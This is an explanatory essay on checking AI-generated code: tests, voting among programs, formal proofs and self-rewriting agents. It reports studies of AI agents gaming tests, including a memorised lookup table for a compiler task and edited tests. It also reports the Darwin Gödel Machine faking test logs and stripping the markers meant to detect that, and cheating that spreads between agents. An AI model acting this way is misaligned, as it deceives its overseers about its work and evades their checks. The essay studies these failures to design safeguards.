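A program's robustness also depends on how it handles failures in other software. If the order system doesn't respond, a well-written program tries again or passes the case to an employee. A badly written one stops, or treats the missing number of days as zero and pays the refund.

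There is little evidence on the robustness of generated code. Improta and colleagues found that the older models' functions had about half as many branches as human-written ones. This fits their suspicion that the models left out error checks, which usually need branches, but doesn't prove it, because the missing branches could have done something else and nobody counted the checks. Newer models may leave out less, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote longer functions.

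The shop can test how the program handles faults by making the order system time out, return nothing or send the same record twice. Agents mostly handled simulated timeouts, with some help from the test software, but whether generated programs handle them as well is untested.

None of these studies tested a live model and its generated program under the same disturbance, so no comparison in the table is measured directly. A comparison marked "inferred" combines separate studies or follows from how the systems work, and "untested" means that these studies give no basis for choosing between the model and the program.

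| Disturbance | Live model | Program it wrote once | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data format | Usually copes | Stops, or misreads the data | Inferred |
| Case nobody foresaw | Improvises, well or badly | Applies a rule that may not fit | Untested |
| Library update | Affected only through its serving software | May not install, or may silently change results | Inferred; program side measured |
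| Hostile wording | Often gives way to adaptive attacks | Unaffected if it never reads the message | Inferred |
| Known loophole | Success may vary between attempts; hard to repair | Works every time until someone repairs it | Inferred |
| Invented package | Installs nothing when it decides a case | May bring in an attacker's code | Inferred; rate of invented names measured |
| Flipped bit | Large target, most flips harmless | Small target, effect depends on the value hit | Inferred |
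| Failing outside service | Agents mostly coped in simulations | Depends on checks that nobody has counted | Untested |

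## Checking generated code before relying on it

Many of a generated program's faults are in its code before it decides a single case, so the shop has a chance to find them before any customer does. The usual checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are these:

| Check | A fault it can find in the refund program | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and static analysis | A call to a function that does not exist | `days < 30` instead of `days <= 30` |
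| Example tests | A refusal on day 30, if someone tests that day | Anything on an input nobody chose |
| Property tests and fuzzing | A crash when an order has no delivery date | Counting the days from the order |
| Comparison with a second program | A `<` in one program and a `<=` in the other | A mistake in both programs |
| Human review | Counting the days from the order | A small slip in a long program |
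| Machine-checked proof | Any departure from the formal specification | A mistake in the specification |

### Compilers, static analysis and tests

A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its programming language. Compiling and static analysis usually take seconds, and neither requires knowing what the program is for. Both mostly find faults that are easy to repair. In the questionnaire that Gao and colleagues summarise, respondents found syntax errors the simplest to fix, while misunderstandings of the task often needed a new prompt or extensive manual work.

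An example test pairs an input with the expected output, such as a return on day 30 with a refund. Passing the test shows that the program is right for that input.

A property test checks a rule that every output must obey, using a tool that generates many inputs in search of a violation. For example, one rule could be that the refund must never exceed the price. Another could be that if the program accepts a parcel on one day, it must accept the same parcel on any earlier day. Checking this second rule is also a metamorphic test, because it compares two runs. A program with `days < 30` obeys both rules, since neither includes the number 30.

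Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and usually checks for crashes. A common version keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and alters it further. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* used fuzzing to choose suitable programming problems, but built its final tests another way because fuzzing can produce inputs that a problem doesn't allow. For example, a refund program that fails when given the delivery date 45 May might not need repair.

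Testers often measure a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Mutation testing is a stricter measure, in which a tool plants small faults, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and counts how many the tests detect. Tests of the refund program on days 12 and 40 would run every line of a simple version and still miss that change. The final tests in *A Systematic Methodology* ran 96.7% of the lines in the reference programs on average but detected 86.1% of the planted faults. Some of the planted faults had no effect on the output, so the tests could not have detected them.

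### Programs that fit the tests instead of the task

Tests are most informative when they were not used to write or select the program. If a tool tries many programs and keeps one because it passes the tests, that program may still fail on other inputs. In that case it has overfitted to the tests, much as a learned model can fit its training examples without learning the task.

Researchers met this problem in automatic program repair years before coding agents existed. GenProg searched for changes to a faulty program that would make it pass its tests, and its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that only two of the 55 defects had a correct repair. For 37 of them, none of the reported repairs produced the right outputs on the test inputs.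 GenProg had accepted these repairs because some test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error.

Most of the repairs that did pass only removed functionality. Of 110 passing repairs from GenProg, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of code or leaving a function early. Some of the deletions by GenProg and two similar systems introduced security weaknesses. Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only remove functionality, and it correctly repaired three defects, at least as many as any of the other systems. When they corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad repairs and ran GenProg again on those defects, it found no repairs.

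Early benchmarks for code-writing models also had too few tests. HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, averaged fewer than ten per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 inputs per problem, altered those automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher than it did.

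Eighteen of the 164 reference solutions also had defects. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because its programmer had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had revealed this error.

Current agents write much larger programs, and the gap between passing tests and doing the job can also be much larger. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the difference between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size,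 although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software selected the table because its visible score was higher, just as GenProg had kept deletions that passed.

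Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database handled every type of query in the visible tests but passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined those types. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. But combining features is also harder than handling them one at a time, and they concede that the database's failures were not deliberate, so the gap measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality rather than how often agents cheat.

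Adding tests of combined features narrowed the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

Tests can also leave out a whole kind of input. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, under continuous human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, about half of which came from that suite. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The established suite checks only that valid programs work. The shop's tests would have the same gap if every order in them had a delivery date.

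Repairs to existing software show a similar but smaller effect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests were wrong, which made the agents' success rates 6.4 percentage points too high on average. Running all of the developers' tests would have missed half of the confirmed wrong repairs.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of that benchmark. Some tests reject correct programs. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass.

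If an agent can edit the tests, it can pass even more easily by changing them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing tests or expected outputs among the shortcuts open to coding agents, along with writing code that recognises particular test inputs. The shop should therefore prevent the agent from editing the tests and keep some of them hidden. Hidden tests stay useful only while their results don't guide the agent's next attempt.

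### Comparing independently written programs

A second program written from the same rule can supply expected answers for thousands of orders, too many to work out by hand. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. With three or more programs, the shop can take the majority answer, an approach called N-version programming.

How much this helps depends on how often the programs fail together. Let $A$ be the event that one program fails on an order and $B$ the event that the other does. Then

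$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose two programs that decide refunds each fail on 1% of orders. If their failures are independent, both fail on $0.01\times0.01=0.01\%$ of orders, or 10 out of 100,000. If half of one program's failures are shared with the other, both fail on $0.01\times0.5=0.5\%$ of orders, or 500 out of 100,000, which is 50 times as many. Because a refund decision is either yes or no, two programs that both fail give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't detect the error.

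In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for systems that must hardly ever fail.

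In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the agents' 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

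Most of the failing programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 is enough. Programs by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. In the worst group of three programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs in a million. A fault that rare would go undetected in 200 random tests about 92% of the time, which explains how these programs were accepted.

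Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting therefore protects the shop well against one unusually bad program, but it can't help when two of the three make the circle mistake.

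Voting among programs helps more when they come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology*, votes among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, while mixed groups achieved 44%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Programs were even more likely to fail together on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, where comparing them would be most useful.

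Models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. On another set with more choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

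The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while the 50% in the refund example measures how often one is wrong when the other is, so the two figures are not comparable. Shared mistakes still matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts any mistake it would have made itself. A second model asked to review the refund program may also accept such mistakes.

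### When one model writes both the program and the tests

Tests contain a second version of the refund rule, because whoever writes them has to decide each expected answer. If the same model writes the program and its tests, the example above applies to how it reads the request. Suppose it misreads the rule in 1% of programs and 1% of sets of tests. If these errors were independent, one program in 10,000 would be wrong and come with tests that also contain a misreading, which could hide the fault. If half of the misread programs came with tests that repeat the misreading, the figure would be one in 200.

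The overlap could be even larger if the model writes the tests after the program and takes the expected answers from its own code. Passing the tests then shows only that the program matches the model's interpretation of the rule. Coverage and mutation testing would not reveal the problem, because the tests may still run every line and detect every planted fault.

The shop can reduce the overlap by having an employee use the written rule to work out the answers for a few cases before the model starts. These cases should include day 30, day 31 and an order that arrived long after the customer placed it. A different model could write further tests from the rule without seeing the program, though the results on shared errors suggest that this would help only partly.

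### Human review

A reviewer who knows what the shop wants can catch a misreading that the program and its tests share. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three public software projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents without being told who had written them. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

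That doesn't mean half of the repairs were wrong. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human programmers, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study also shows how much reviewers' judgments vary. The maintainers examined 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted the agents' results to account for this. For the shop, one reviewer's approval or rejection is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, and two reviewers may disagree about a good program.

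Review also takes longer as programs grow. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now produce more code than developers can read. A reviewer with only an hour could start with the written rule and the tests' expected answers, since a mistake in either can make every automatic check misleading.

### What a proof establishes

A test covers one input, while a proof can cover every input at once. The developer writes a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do. For the refund program, it might be

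$$\text{for every order } o:\qquad \text{pays}(o)\iff \text{days}(o)\le 30,$$

where $\text{days}(o)$ is the number of days from delivery to return. A person or an AI agent then writes a proof that the program satisfies this statement, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. If the program contained `days < 30`, the proof would fail at day 30, even if no tester had ever thought of that day.

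The proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. If the specification's author had written $\text{days}(o)<30$, the checker would accept a proof of the faulty program and reject any attempted proof of the correct one. If $\text{days}(o)$ counted from the order date, the program could be proved correct and still refuse customers who are owed money.

A specification can also be true but too weak. Suppose it requires only that the program never pay after day 30:

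$$\text{pays}(o)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{days}(o)\le 30.$$

A program that refuses every refund satisfies the specification. GenProg's deletions similarly met the stated requirement by removing functions the program was meant to perform, though here the requirement is a formal one. An agent searching for an easy proof could find such a program, so a person should settle the specification first and the agent should not be able to change it. The shop can also test the specification by checking that it requires a refund on day 30, forbids one on day 31, and rejects a program that never pays.

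A proof also relies on a simplified description of the machine. It normally assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly and that the courier's dates are true. It can also miss differences in arithmetic. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs compared an angle with a limit differently from the reference program, though the two methods were mathematically equivalent. The required comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the programs gave different answers in close cases. A proof that assumed exact comparisons would have found the two methods equivalent.

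Until recently, the main obstacle to writing proofs was the expert labour required. By 2026, AI agents were writing very long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, which makes that obstacle much smaller. We can learn less from these results about how to specify what code should do, because mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem states, while a business rule often leaves cases open, such as a returned parcel that the courier loses.

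Engineers routinely use formal methods in chip design and have found many software bugs with them. For everyday programs, the benefit depends on how much of the task anyone can state precisely. The 30-day rule takes one line to state. But the program may also use a model to check whether a customer's message describes a damaged kettle, and nobody can write a complete formal definition of such a message. The shop could still prove that the program never pays after day 30, whatever the model's output.

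## Checking a system that keeps rewriting its own code

A test or a proof covers one version of a program. If an agent keeps changing the refund program, tests of Monday's version are weak evidence about Friday's. An agent may revise the program or its own tools and instructions, and a model may write the code that trains or tests its successor. In each case, every round starts from the result of the last, so any fault that nobody catches carries over into later rounds.

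### An agent revising a program

Suppose an agent improves the refund program every week. It starts from the existing code, which may be its only record of what the shop wants. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. The next agent can't distinguish this rule from one the shop asked for, and may write tests that preserve it. The best time to catch the rule is when it first appears, because a reviewer then sees a few new lines that nobody requested.

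In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) measured how vulnerabilities accumulate when nobody reviews the changes. They started with ten C and Java programs in which experts and several analysis tools had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request: to make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or improve it generally. After every round, the researchers checked the new version for vulnerabilities with analysis tools and by hand.

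The earliest versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each, and the average rose to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. Since the original programs had none, the increase must be between two later versions.

One program originally kept users' input separate from its database commands. By the second round of rewriting, GPT-4o had simplified the code and removed this separation. By round 4, the program was building commands by joining pieces of text, and by round 10 a new layer of code had several injection weaknesses. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, general requests to 67, and requests for security to 38. When asked for more security, the model improved it on balance in 27% of rounds, mostly in the first three.

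The 387 distinct vulnerabilities average about ten for each of the 40 sequences of revisions, but late versions had about six at a time, so later rounds seem to have removed some vulnerabilities but added more. Part of the increase may have come from the programs becoming more complex, since vulnerability counts rose with complexity. The experiment had no comparison group of human programmers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds between human reviews, but they did not test that limit.

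An accurate explanation of a vulnerability does not guarantee a successful repair. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites a study in which more than 98% of GPT-4o's explanations of vulnerabilities were accurate, but repairs guided by them did not always remove the underlying problem.

### How long the faults stay

In real projects, people can correct an agent's mistakes between rounds. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI coding assistants wrote or helped write in 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new finding remained in the project's latest version.

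About 9% of the commits introduced at least one finding. Of the 464,900 findings that the researchers could follow, 22.7% remained. The share was 21.3% for findings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so a finding that outlasts the first weeks may well stay for a long time. Most findings were minor, with 89.3% concerning code that was untidy or hard to maintain. AI commits removed slightly more of these maintainability findings than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security findings as they removed.

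The remaining faults may still be fixed, and some of the others may have disappeared only because someone deleted the code. Two of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic tracking had correctly classified about 85% of the findings as surviving or not.

The study had no human-written commits for comparison. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared 648,959 lines written by agents and people in the same 215 projects. With every merged set of changes weighted equally, developers modified agent-written lines at a rate about 17% lower than for human-written lines. This counts against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but it doesn't show that the code is better, because faulty code also stays unchanged if nobody notices the fault.

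### An agent revising its own tools and instructions

A coding agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. If the agent may edit that software, one fault can affect all its later work. Suppose the shop's agent changes its test tool so that a test that runs out of time counts as a pass. Any program it writes after that, and its next change to itself, may pass tests that it should fail. A program outside the agent that runs the tests and records the results could expose the fault.

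The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which was built from a coding agent with two simple tools. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for a coding agent, so the researchers used tests instead.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A model usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement, but the underlying language model never changes. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

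After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the experiment, up from 20.0%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect when a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of tasks.

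At least part of the remaining gain carried over to other tasks and to a newer language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice the original agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

The tests may have contributed more to this progress than the agent's analysis of its failures. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) analysed 145 modifications from the published records. If the agent's analysis had guided the edits closely, a new agent should have been more likely to solve the failed task that its parent had analysed than the parent's other failed tasks. It solved the analysed task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about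 six. Each agent was tested only once, so some of these changes were due to chance.

He then simulated edits that were equally likely to help or harm, and let the system's selection rules choose among them. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost the same as the real result. Selection could therefore have produced the improvement, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did. Self-editing did have one measurable advantage on SWE-bench, where 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

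If selection accounts for most of the progress, the system will keep whatever raises the test score and may lose abilities that the tests don't cover. An agent with a higher total score may also have lost the ability to do one of the six tasks the shop relies on, so a tester should compare results task by task.

### False reports of tests

In long sessions, the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a test command and its results as text without running anything. In one record, it listed six tests as passed when none had run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a false log became part of the agent's working text, and the agent then treated its changes as tested.

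Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop imitating tool calls. Their software added markers to the records of real tool calls, and a scoring program treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of imitation. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to. Without them, the scoring program could not detect imitated calls, so choosing by score alone would have favored this agent.

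The scoring program was hidden from the agents. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. But the program depended on markers created by code that the agents could edit, so hiding it wasn't enough to prevent gaming. A safer design would record tool calls in software outside the agents' control.

This failure occurs in more than one system. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a benchmark audit, has categories for claiming to have run a command that is not in the record and for editing tests to weaken them.

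### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents share a record of their work, one agent can copy another's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The shared record influenced later rounds much as edited instructions would, although the agents did not rewrite themselves.

Each agent received a programming problem with a wrong expected answer in one test, so no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report an impossible task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. These results come from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6-luna:

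| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it, because agents could still use the code as an example. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

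The habit could also carry over to another task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new session with only the previous agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

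The experiments probably overstate the rate in ordinary work, where a program can usually pass the tests without cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### A model writing code for its successor

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Some of that code trains and tests new models, so a fault in it can affect a successor's training or its testing.

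A fault in training code can affect the new model's parameters. If the code leaves the end marker of each reply out of the loss, as in the GLM-5.3-Flash example, correcting the code later does not repair a model already trained with it. A fault in evaluation code can make developers choose the wrong model. For example, a script that counts a crash as a pass could favour a model whose programs crash, and that model might then write the next evaluation script.

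Weaknesses can also spread by a longer route, through training data. Improta and colleagues point out that developers reuse AI-written code and later models train on it, so a common weakness can reach far beyond the project where it started.

None of the studies above follows a fault from one generation of models to the next. Zhang and colleagues mention rewriting the training code as a future step but did not include it in their experiment. Developers can still check each stage by running metamorphic tests on the training code, whoever wrote it, and trying an evaluation script on answers known to be right or wrong. An older evaluation that the current model did not write can also reveal a mistake shared by that model's training code and its new evaluation.

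### Why a system cannot simply vouch for its successor

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes a mathematical obstacle to having each version of a system prove that the next one is safe. A sufficiently powerful formal system (a set of axioms and rules for proving statements) cannot straightforwardly establish the reliability of another system as strong as itself.

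Suppose an agent accepts only what it can prove in a system $S$, and its successor will also use $S$. To trust all the successor's future proofs, the agent would have to prove in $S$ that

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } \varphi,\ \text{then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

for every statement $\varphi$. Let $\varphi$ be the false statement $0=1$. The agent would then have proved that $S$ never proves $0=1$, which means that $S$ is free of contradictions. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. If $S$ did produce such a proof, it would be inconsistent and could prove anything, including that an unsafe successor was safe.

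A stronger system can verify a weaker one, but each successor would then have to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor. The survey left open whether researchers could overcome this problem.

Checking each change against a fixed specification avoids part of this problem. Every version of the refund program must be proved to pay exactly when the parcel comes back within 30 days of delivery. This specification concerns orders and days, not the reliability of future proofs, so no version has to show that the next one's reasoning is sound. Each version needs a new proof, but the specification stays the same, and so does the proof checker, which the shop still has to trust.

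The same approach can limit what an agent installs. A small outer program that the agent can't edit could allow a new version only if its proof passes the checker. Engineers could prove that the outer program always runs the checker, and doing so wouldn't require them to prove in general that everything the checker accepts is true.

A refund rule is easy to state precisely, but nobody has a complete formal definition of a good coding agent. According to the survey, nobody can formally verify that a specification expresses what people want, either. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible keeps dumping the same dirt and collecting it again. Every new version of the robot could satisfy that requirement and still leave the floor dirty.

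### Safeguards and how far researchers have tested them

Developers can keep a fixed set of tests that neither the agent nor the selection process sees. In He's experiments, small language models revised their own written instructions and were scored on held-out questions. After up to eight revisions, accuracy had risen by 13 to 15 points if the original instructions contained a planted mistake, but by less than one point if they did not. The held-out questions thus distinguished progress from mere change, though the experiments covered only small models and short loops. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after the work passes hidden tests, but did not test this rule.

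Saving every version lets developers find a harmful change and return to an earlier agent. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive to discover the missing markers. The system also scored 50% on SWE-bench with the archive, compared with 23% when it always built on its latest working version, though that comparison measured coding ability and didn't test recovery from a harmful change. Restoring an old agent doesn't correct the programs the faulty one has already written or remove its false reports from a shared record. Vaid leaves the question of how to remove rejected cheats from such a record to future research.

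Some experimental evidence supports separating the code an agent may change from the code that judges it. In He's first experiment, a model could rewrite the rules for the length and format of its answers. Its revisions of sound instructions lowered accuracy by 19 points on average, and more than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form. In a second experiment, the model could not change those rules, and the average loss was at most one point. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the separation may not account for all of the improvement.

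In one comparison, changing only one section of the instructions broke slightly fewer correct answers than rewriting all of them for one model, but more for another. For the second model, rejecting revisions that lowered the score on a development set helped more, reducing the share of correct answers broken by complete rewrites from 14.0% to 9.6%.

Zhang and colleagues confined their agents to isolated environments with time limits, and did not let them edit the archive or the rules for choosing parents. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but they did not compare these restrictions with looser ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools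 while working on a task. Such a system would have to pause after every change for each version to be tested before use.
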